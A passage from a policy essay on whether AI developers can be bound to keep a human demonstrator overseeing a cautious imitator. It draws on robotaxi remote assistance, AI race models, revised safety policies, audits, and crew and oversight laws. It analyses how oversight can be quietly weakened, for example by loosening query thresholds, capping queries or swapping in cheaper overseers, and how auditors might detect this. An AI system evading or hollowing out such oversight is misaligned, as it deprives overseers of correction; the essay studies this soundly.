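Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote advice, so each company in effect decides for itself how much is safe.

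At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about three metres in 250 milliseconds. This would matter a lot if the helper were steering, but most of these companies leave steering and braking entirely to the car. A person needs much longer than that to look at the scene and reply. At Waymo the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and in five seconds the same car would travel 67 metres. In the earlier formula for the cost of a query, the extra tenth of a second on calls to the Philippines would hardly change the time to get an answer, while lower wages could cut the price considerably.

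Hiring abroad has also drawn political opposition. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Republican congressman Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's use of workers in the Philippines.

### The school bus

All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But his office cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a helper.

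The office asks whether a slow connection gave the helper an outdated view, and whether the helper had a US driving licence, which Waymo doesn't require of its staff abroad. It answers neither question in its report, so the case is not evidence that foreign helpers are worse. Helpers may also explain only part of the problem. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports that in February 2026 federal regulators were looking into many instances of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses.

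The case shows that a car's ability to reject advice is weakest when it most needs help. A car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But when it requests help with something it can't interpret, it may have no independent basis for rejecting the answer.

The cautious imitator cannot have such a check, because the demonstrator's choice is correct by definition. A careless answer becomes both the action taken and evidence for the models that predicted it. An operator that saves money on the quality of its demonstrators could therefore do lasting damage without changing the query rate or α.

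### Tesla takes the monitors out of its cars

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car as well as remote helpers. On 22 January 2026 it began removing the monitors from the taxis, but at first they only moved to cars that followed behind, as Hurd (2026) describes in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’*. This probably cost Tesla more than leaving a monitor in the taxi, because it needed a second vehicle, so Tesla could save money only after removing the following cars too.

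Grzelewski reports that Tesla's taxis had by then crashed 14 times in about 800,000 paid miles, or once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate that Tesla gives for human drivers. But the total includes a taxi backing into a pole or tree at 1 mile an hour and a collision between a bus and a stationary taxi. Tesla kept its descriptions of the crashes secret until May. Once released, they showed that inattentive human drivers had caused most of the crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

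Tesla's driverless fleet stayed small for months. The company began rides without monitors in Dallas and Houston in April (*TSLA Q1 2026 Update*, 2026). In July, an analyst asked why it still had vehicles "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds", according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, replied that even a few vehicles could cover a lot of miles. The finance chief also said that Tesla wanted to solve software and operational problems in a smaller fleet first.

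By August, Tesla's taxis in Austin seem to have been running without monitors. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reports that volunteers logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, all without a monitor. The volunteers' tracking project records only the rides its users take, and its creator had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's taxi team.

On 3 September Tesla put into service the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). An on-board monitor could not take over the driving in a Cybercab, so Tesla can't easily reverse its decision for these cars.

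The fleet then grew quickly. In October Tesla announced that more than 300 Cybercabs were serving Austin, according to EcoPortal's *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin* (2026). By late November the Texas register listed 1,107, though riders had logged only 518 of them, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* adds that Tesla was running its older Model Y taxis in six other cities in Texas and Florida. Its cars in the San Francisco area still had drivers because of California's rules.

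It is unclear whether the service became more dangerous without monitors. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 24 crashes of driverless Tesla taxis by the end of September, with three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Motorhead concludes that crashes were growing faster than miles, but Tesla's mileage figures suggest they were growing more slowly. Tesla reported 380,000 miles without monitors in July and about a million some six weeks later, according to Electrek, and Motorhead puts the total at nearly 2 million by the end of September. That makes roughly nine crashes in the first 380,000 miles, or one every 42,000, and 15 in the next 1.6 million, or one every 107,000. The crash counts are small, the dates don't match exactly, and outsiders can't check the mileage.

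### When the helper drives

Tesla gives its remote helpers more power than the other companies do. As a last resort, they can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. In July 2025 a helper took over a car that wouldn't move forward, drove it over a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another drove into a construction barricade, and in May a third hit a tree stump in Houston while freeing a car from a dead-end road.

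By November, Motorhead had found five crashes with a remote helper driving. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the helper took control. None of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote person driving. Waymo has a tool that lets a helper move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but the company told the senator in February that it had used the tool only in training.

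Tesla's crash reports don't show how often remote driving fails. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, but crash reports only cover collisions. Helpers may have freed thousands of other cars without trouble. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate because Tesla doesn't publish how many times helpers took control.

The accidents fit Bainbridge's warning about people who have to take over without time to form a picture of the situation. Tesla's helpers wait for requests and then connect to a car already in difficulty. They see the scene through cameras and can't feel the car move. The imitator's demonstrator would start from a similar position, but chooses one action at a time, and the theorems allow unlimited time to think.

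### Why the companies still pay for helpers

Tesla removed the monitors and kept the helpers, as their costs would lead one to expect. A taxi company with a paid monitor in every car saves nothing on drivers, while one helper may serve 20 cars. Removing the monitor therefore saves up to 20 times as much per car as removing the helper would.

Companies also lose few customers by using helpers. The floor of the New York Stock Exchange lost business because traders could go to a faster market, but a taxi passenger will hardly notice a pause of a few seconds. Without a helper, a taxi can get stuck, which annoys the passenger, blocks the road and forces the company to send somebody out. Tesla gives this as its reason for remote driving.

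When a driverless taxi stops and can't continue, somebody has to help it, so the company benefits from a remote helper immediately. An imitator with a high α carries on without help, and a demonstrator who mainly prevents rare disasters offers no such daily return. The survival of remote helpers is therefore good evidence that companies keep people who cost little and restore revenue, but much weaker evidence that they would keep somebody whose only contribution is caution.

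Zoox told the senator that it tracks how busy its helpers are and responds to overload by adding people, moving requests to another centre or reducing the number of taxis available. Reducing the number of taxis loses fares but protects the threshold for asking for help, whereas a budget would make a robot ask less when fewer people are on duty. However, Zoox described this in a letter defending its practices, and didn't say how often it had taken taxis off the road.

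### The number nobody will give

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles requested help and how often the human's answer changed what the vehicle did. All seven declined to disclose the frequency. Tesla left the question out of its reply and made only a general reference to trade secrets. May Mobility argued that its rate was changing too quickly to be informative and that companies measure it differently, so comparisons could mislead.

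Waymo gave two reasons that are hard to reconcile. It described the raw number of requests as "not material to understanding the performance" of its system, but also argued that the figures would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress. If competitors could learn that much from the figures, a regulator should be able to learn something from them too.

Waymo let an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its helper programme in 2025. The auditors visited a centre, examined the training and checked whether the helpers were advising the cars rather than driving them remotely. Waymo's description of the audit doesn't mention the rate of requests, but the visit shows that a company can let an inspector examine its operation without publishing everything.

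Publishing the query rate without the threshold for asking could give companies another reason to loosen that threshold. Waymo's cars sometimes ask for a second opinion even when they could confidently proceed. If newspapers ranked companies by requests per mile, the most cautious cars would look the least capable, and a company could improve its rank by making its cars ask less. Markey's office encourages this reading by treating frequent help as a sign that the cars aren't truly autonomous.

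### Better driving or a looser threshold

Waymo's cars may be requesting help less often because they have learned to handle situations that used to confuse them. The company may also have stopped them from asking for some second opinions, or more of their miles may be on easy roads. Outsiders can't tell from the falling rate alone which of these explains it.

A change to Tesla's driver-assistance software shows how hard they are to separate. Earlier versions immediately handed control to the person in the driver's seat when certain errors occurred. The newer version keeps trying to recover by itself. Hurd reports that this happened twice on a drive from Los Angeles to New York, and the car recovered both times. The trip therefore counted as having no human takeovers, but it would have had two under the old rule.

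Hurd links this change to Tesla's confidence in removing its monitors. The recoveries may show real skill, since a car that can get itself out of trouble doesn't need to hand over to a human. But the software also no longer calls for a human immediately in a situation where it used to, and two successes are too few to rule out even a failure rate of three in four.

Crash records provide better evidence. By Waymo's own count, its cars were in 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury over 127 million miles than human drivers in the same areas. If Waymo had loosened its threshold recklessly, a record this long should show some of the damage. But helpers were available throughout, so the record reflects the combined performance of the cars and the helpers. Better driving elsewhere could also have hidden a small increase in risk.

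Even when a failure is visible, its cause can be impossible to determine. In August a passenger in Austin filmed a Tesla taxi that crept towards a row of plastic posts, reversed, crept forward again and drove through them. Street images show that the posts had stood there since at least February 2024. According to The Next Web, it isn't clear whether a helper approved the manoeuvre. The car may have requested help and received a bad answer, or its threshold for requesting help may have been too loose to trigger a request.

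The companies could find out which explanation is right. All seven log their remote sessions, so an engineer could replay old requests through the new software. Where the software no longer requests help, the driving has improved if it now chooses what the helper advised, but the threshold has become looser if it chooses what the helper rejected. Replays would miss new kinds of trouble, and some helpers' answers were wrong, as with the school bus, but the comparison would still be far more informative than the number of requests. An outside auditor could repeat it without making the logs public.

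## Could a developer bind itself to keep the human?

A developer that launches a cautious imitator may sincerely intend to keep α low and a demonstrator on standby. A few years later, it will probably have a long record without accidents, a standby bill of $8,400 a week for a handful of queries, and rivals that never wait for a human. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner will want to abandon it later even though nothing unexpected has happened. The developer could have predicted all three developments on the first day, so none is new evidence that raising α is safe.

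A developer can lose profit because it can't bind itself to keep the demonstrator. Suppose customers would pay an extra $12,000 a week for a service with a demonstrator. Staffing the demonstrator's desk costs $8,400 a week, so the developer would gain $3,600 a week. But once customers have signed a year's contract, it could close the desk and keep the whole $12,000. Customers who foresee this won't pay extra, and the developer then has no commercial reason to open the desk.

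### When can a developer in a race afford caution?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e, called "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

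Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team has to choose a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. It would then get slightly less than s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore hold off the challenge only if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which makes the highest safety level it can afford:

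s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3, the leader has room for a safety level of 0.3 if e is 1, or 0.6 if e is 0.5. Without a lead, it has no room for any precautions.

The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
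| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows the race is close, cuts its precautions. But the model assumes that even the smallest lead decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* lets the outcome depend partly on chance. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. It also finds that disclosure can reduce risk, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less.

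The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The risk of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, grows as the leading firm's technology gets further ahead of safety. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, self-interest can make the leader pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either racing or pausing can sustain itself. A clean record could therefore do extra damage if firms take it as proof of low risk, because they would have less reason to hold back.

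In this model, firms find it harder to hold back if they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The earlier result that ignorance is safest concerned knowledge of a rival's capability, which shows a firm how close the race is. Seeing whether the rival has slowed down serves a different purpose, because it lets a firm slow down too. A developer that wants others to keep their demonstrators should therefore publish its α and its query records, which need not reveal how capable its next model is.

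How long a lead lasts also depends on how much caution slows the developer. Suppose a developer uses its imitator for AI research and is six months ahead of an autonomous rival. If queries to the demonstrator make its research take 60 per cent longer, and progress is proportional to speed, the rival catches up in 16 months. If research takes only 6 per cent longer, the lead lasts almost nine years, so a developer with a low query rate can keep its demonstrator for a long time without falling behind.

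If only one developer is cautious, the others can still cause a disaster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies that each put half their computing power into making AI more capable. The assumed probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one company slows almost to a halt, the others reduce their share only to 35 per cent, and the probability falls to 57 per cent. A rule that slowed all three would cut it to 6 per cent. The scenario is illustrative, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. In the model, a voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again, mainly by improving its chance of winning the market.

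People may also respond to a race less rationally than the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, but the planned comparison did not support an effect of risk level. The opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind mattered more. If managers react the same way, even a large danger may not be enough to make a developer keep its promise.

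### What a promise would have to fix

The promise "We will always keep a human in the loop" specifies almost nothing. A useful promise would specify at least who counts as the demonstrator, how long that person has to answer, what happens if nobody does, the value of α, and which models are in the collection and their prior weights.

In the example with models X, Y and Z, suppose the developer has promised an α of 0.05, prior weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an experienced demonstrator, two minutes per answer, and a system that stops if no answer comes. Z is the true model, so the demonstrator would pick action A 20 per cent of the time. The promised system picks it 34 per cent of the time at the first step. Each row of the table weakens only one of these five terms.

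| Term | What the developer does | How often the system picks A |
|---|---|---|
| α | Raises it to 0.2 | 82% |
| Prior weights | Cuts Z's weight to 0.04 and divides the rest between X and Y in proportion | 82% |
| Demonstrator | Hires a cheaper person, who picks A nine times in ten | 83% |
| Time to answer | Allows five seconds, so the demonstrator guesses A or B at random | 55% |
| No answer | Lets the top-ranked model decide, and staffs the desk eight hours a day | 67% |

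In the second row, Z falls just below the threshold even though α hasn't changed. In the last three rows, the imitator still sends a query on seven steps in ten, so checking α and the query rate wouldn't reveal the change.

A developer could also keep all five terms but redefine a step, so that each answer covers an hour of work instead of one action. Or it could apply the promise to one product, then move customers to another.

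A promise that fixes every detail would be too rigid, because the developer may later find a better collection of models or discover that stopping is dangerous. To leave room for changes, the promise could let the developer lower α at any time but require public notice and outside approval before raising it.

### How earlier promises fared

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with plans it would follow whatever its rivals did, and industry-wide recommendations it would not commit to following alone.

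Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the world could become less safe. It says this situation had not yet arisen, which means Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause because it expected to face this pressure, before it had to pause.

In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company alone might be unable to provide some of the strongest protections. Instead of changing the old promise openly, the company could have kept it in name by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

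Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to build stronger safeguards, which it activated in May 2025 at a cost it considered reasonable. The promise worked while it was affordable, but that precedent doesn't help with a human demonstrator whose cost keeps rising relative to the machine's.

Semafor reports that one Anthropic board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens when he heard them, which worked because he couldn't loosen the ropes when he wanted to.

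An earlier change to the policy is closer to a quiet increase in α. In October 2024 Anthropic kept its pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed one trigger for a comprehensive assessment from three months' worth of improvements to six, saying the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of other work. That may well have been a good reason, but someone who checked only the main pledge would not have noticed the change.

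The policy is also easy to amend. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The company has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. Anthropic lists three further versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026. The number of revisions shows that a promise in this form can't bind the company, though it doesn't show that the policy became weaker.

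When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

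Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. If every company had such a clause, a single careless release could lower the standard for all of them. The duty to announce an adjustment is still valuable because it rules out silent ones. But a clause like this would be almost useless for the imitator. Rivals without a demonstrator are already on the market, so the condition for loosening the threshold would be met on the first day.

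### Contracts and insurance

Customers could write the five terms into their contracts and sue if the developer broke them. To deter the developer, the expected penalty would have to exceed the savings. Closing a desk that costs $8,400 a week saves about $437,000 a year. If customers have a one-in-four chance of finding out within the year, the penalty must be more than about $1.75 million.

But the customer and the developer can also agree to drop the clause, and both may want to. A customer gets faster and cheaper work without the demonstrator, while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. The contract is most useful where the customer would itself suffer the harm, as a hospital might. Companies routinely sign contracts about the price and reliability of AI services. A contract that fixes α would be new, because nobody has yet deployed this imitator.

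An insurer has a more direct interest in preventing accidents. It could demand access to the settings, charge more for a higher α, and refuse to pay if the developer had secretly dismissed the demonstrator. Insurers already cover some failures of AI systems. But if the policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer has no more financial reason than the developer to care about harm beyond that sum. It would also struggle to set a price, because both it and the developer can learn little about rare disasters from a clean record. A developer that finds the conditions too expensive can go without cover unless its customers or the law require it.

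### Outside audits

The imitator's design makes some kinds of cheating easy to detect. An auditor with the models, their prior weights, the full log and α can recalculate θ for any step and compare it with what the system did. Over 1,000 steps on which θ was 0.1, there should be 100 queries, give or take 20. If the log contains only 50, the developer has probably capped the queries or used a different α.

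The auditor would also need to see who answered and how long each person took. A log can't show whether a demonstrator was paying attention, but the auditor could check by inserting test cases, provided the imitator didn't learn from the answers.

AI companies already accept some outside review. Waymo, for example, let a firm examine its remote-help programme. Anthropic's February policy provides for an annual outside check on whether the company followed its main procedures, but not on whether the results were safe. It also requires an outside review of the company's risk reports, but only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms. Anthropic judged that its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running trials.

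In September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Each company is to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results, so a company that ignored its auditor might lose nothing.

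Audits can also encourage companies to take other risks. In Gan's model, when every company raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they race faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. A developer with a well-audited demonstrator might similarly feel safe enough to use its imitator for more dangerous work.

### Promises that depend on rivals

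A developer could promise to keep its demonstrator as long as its rivals keep theirs. The rivals would enforce the promise by dismissing their own if it broke its word. Some industry leaders have said they would like a similar arrangement for AI development as a whole. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also preferred a joint pause but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both and analyses when such an agreement could work.

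In this model, stopping is irreversible, and a firm may want to stop only if its rival does too. Both firms eventually stop if each sees immediately when the other does, but they may continue until disaster if they find out too slowly. Neither stops when each thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic that will never stop. With moderate trust, it is possible that both stop or that neither does, and finding out somewhat faster can make things worse because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

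A demonstrator is easier to restore than a stopped project, so a developer would risk less by going first. But outsiders can't see α, and companies already keep their rates of human assistance secret. Without audits, each developer could suspect that the others had raised α, and the agreement might collapse even if all of them had kept it.

Anthropic's current policy contains two conditional promises. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition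 holds, and the second promise does not apply if even one of those competitors has failed to contain the risk.

A lead may protect such an agreement only for a while. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreed pause in which a follower that cheated would initially need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After both sides had kept to the pause for two years, the follower would need less than six months. An agreement to keep human demonstrators would weaken in the same way if computing power kept growing while it was in force, because a developer that cheated could use more of it at once. Auditors would therefore have to check more often as time went on.

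### Technical locks

A developer could build the promise into the software. For example, the developer, an auditor and a customer representative might each hold a separate digital key, and the system would raise α only if two of the three approved. Any of them could lower α alone. The system could also delay any increase by 90 days to give customers time to object or leave.

The key-holders could enforce this without going to court, and the developer couldn't change the setting quietly or in a hurry. However, α is only one of the five terms. Software can also lock the models, their prior weights and the rule for unanswered queries, but it can't detect when a poorly trained replacement takes over from an expert. If the locked settings turn out to be dangerous, the delay also postpones the repair, so the key-holders would need a way to shut the system down at once.

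Hardware can bind a company more firmly than software. The design of Tesla's Cybercab, for example, commits the company to doing without a human driver, but it is hard to see what hardware would force a developer to keep a human demonstrator. As long as the developer owns the models, it can copy them into new software without the restriction. This would take a few days' engineering, and the developer could lose trust if anyone noticed. It could even keep the restricted imitator running for customers who insist on it and sell everyone else a second system that never queries the human demonstrator.

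## Could a law keep the human in place?

A developer can change its promise to keep the human, and its rivals never made one. A law can solve both problems, at least within one country. Governments already require people in several jobs that machines could largely do.

### Pilots, train crews and petrol attendants

European rules require two pilots on all commercial jets and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers would like to let one pilot fly alone for two to two and a half hours at a time during the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined this idea for the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, and concluded that safety equal to that with two pilots at the controls "can currently not be demonstrated".

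One reason is that a second pilot notices some things better than devices do. In a simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to realise that a colleague was incapacitated, and the available sensors were slower and less accurate. A pilot can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, and so could a demonstrator woken while on call at home. In one simulated flight, the pilot flying alone made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport, and nobody corrected it until the other pilot came back.

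The manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of the systems they planned, so the study didn't prove that the idea is dangerous. But the existing rule requires a second pilot until somebody proves that one is enough.

The estimated cost of the second pilot depends on the proposal. The bank UBS estimated that single-pilot flying could bring almost $15 billion in profit, according to AirlineGeeks' *ALPA Releases Statement Warning of Single-Pilot Aircraft*. Rutten and colleagues expect no such benefit from the more modest plan of letting one pilot sleep during the cruise, unless regulators also let crews work longer shifts.

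Pilots' unions defend the rule. Their international federation, IFALPA, doubts that the dangers of flying with one pilot could ever be managed well enough. In a UBS survey of 8,000 people, more than half said they would refuse to travel in a plane with no pilot at all, the South China Morning Post reported.

*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA has postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030. In the meantime, EASA wants new cockpit technology proven on normal flights with two pilots. An imitator's operator could likewise test a looser threshold while the demonstrator still answers every query that the strict threshold produces.

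US trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. In 2013 an oil train with a crew of one derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016, but dropped the plan in 2019 because accident data didn't show that one-person crews were less safe. An appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, and the agency issued a two-person rule in April 2024.

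In August 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit rejected the railways' challenge to the rule by two votes to one (*Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*, 2026). The FRA still had no statistics showing that a second person prevents accidents. It relied on research into the demands of the job, a rise of more than 40 per cent between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human error, and the length of freight trains, which can be nearly three miles. It also cited first-hand accounts, including one from a conductor who ran out onto the front of the engine to warn a child on the track.

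The judges accepted this evidence because serious rail accidents are rare, and demanding statistical certainty would mean waiting for enough of them to happen. They quoted an earlier ruling that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". The dissenting judge objected that the FRA hadn't linked the accidents to crew size. The National Taxpayers Union argues in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have been operating safely.

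The rule has many exemptions. Smaller railways may keep one-person operations that were at least two years old when it took effect, and may start new ones without hazardous cargo after notifying the FRA. They must fit an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then stops the train if the driver doesn't respond. The largest railways, and any railway that wants to start carrying hazardous cargo with a crew of one, need the FRA's approval. To get it, they must submit a risk assessment, wait through a 60-day public comment period, and convince the FRA that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. Railways that get approval must report safety data every year.

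The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. At $50 an hour, that would pay to staff only about one and a half conductor positions around the clock nationwide, so the estimate can't include many conductors' wages. The railways said the largest cost would be the savings they missed out on, and called the approval test "virtually impossible to satisfy". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit found no support for either claim.

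More than 98.5 per cent of about 13,500 public comments supported the proposed rule. The rule has survived a lawsuit and a change of government. The previous administration issued it, but the Trump administration defended it in court, and the engineers' union BLET thanked the administration for doing so.

New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949. CBS News reports that the law refers to "the fire hazards directly associated with dispensing fuel". Oregon passed a looser ban a decade later that allowed self-service in some areas, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Drivers in the other 49 states now fill their own tanks, so fire risk has become hard to defend as a reason for the ban.

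Other reasons have replaced it. Craig Coughlin, the speaker of the state assembly, refuses to allow a vote on repeal and says repeal would eliminate "thousands and thousands of jobs" (Lakewood Alerts, *New Jersey Assembly Leader Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push*). In a June 2026 poll, 64 per cent of voters supported the ban and 24 per cent opposed it, almost the same as in 2012 (Antonelli, 2026, *New Jersey drivers still don't want to pump their own gas*).

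The ban's supporters also fear that optional self-service would become compulsory. A state senator predicts this in Lakewood Alerts' *Legislators* and expects that drivers would get no discount. The latest repeal bill dates from January 2026, according to LegiPlex's *Motorist Fueling Choice and Convenience Act* (2026).

All three rules have defenders who notice when the person is missing. Pilots and train crews have unions, and New Jersey drivers like staying in their cars. An imitator's customers may never learn that it has a demonstrator, so a law protecting that job would need support from people worried about AI in general.

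### Rules for automated systems

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow fully autonomous taxis to operate with nobody from the company on board if the city approves, but require at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Less capable taxis and all buses need somebody on board. No final version of the guidelines had appeared online by October 2025.

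At $30 an hour, China's ratio of one officer for every three taxis costs $10 per taxi per hour. Waymo's helpers, with an estimated 23 to 28 moving cars each, would cost a little over $1 per car at the same wage. A fixed ratio also doesn't depend on how often the machines need help. For the 10,000 agents in the earlier illustration, China's ratio would require more than 3,300 demonstrators, about 30 times the 110 who could handle the queries, and they would spend 97 per cent of their time waiting. The ratio doesn't make a car ask for help, so an operator could employ every required officer and still loosen the threshold so that its cars ask less often.

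China has since adopted a mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard requires a way to override and deactivate the system, according to CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving comes closer to regulating the query itself. Every autonomous vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off and approve manoeuvres remotely. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a safe state, propose manoeuvres and leave the decision to the supervisor. It must refuse an instruction that would endanger people. Unlike a staffing ratio, the law specifies an event that triggers a query and what the vehicle does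 while it waits. But a traffic violation is much easier to define in advance than the unfamiliar situations in which an imitator should ask.

In the United States, Senator Markey followed up the inquiry into remote helpers by announcing a bill. Senator Markey's office (2026) said in March that the bill would set standards for where helpers work, their qualifications and the delay on their connections, and would require companies to report on their operations. He also asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate. The three standards concern the quality of the help, and only the reporting duty could reveal how often cars request it.

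In Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, doctors would check only the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, Politico reported in January 2026. After that, the company Doctronic's system could handle the class by itself and pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Even if the doctors found no mistakes in 250 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent, by the rule of three (at 95 per cent confidence). That rate may be acceptable for renewing a familiar drug, and the trial excludes some riskier ones. But 250 cases without a mistake would be far too little evidence to justify dismissing a demonstrator who prevents rare catastrophes.

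The broadest requirement, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, is that companies design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, overrule its output and stop it. For some uses of biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

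These duties don't yet apply. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, Article 14 won't require a system to ask for help when it is uncertain. An imitator with α at 0.5 never queries anyone, but its operator might still comply by giving a trained employee a screen and a stop button.

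### Can a law make an unsafe system look safe?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks such requirements can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they depend on oversight that, according to the research, people do badly. Overseers often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and they may overrule it when it is right. The requirement still reassures the public, so governments can adopt algorithms they would otherwise struggle to justify. If something goes wrong, the agency and supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

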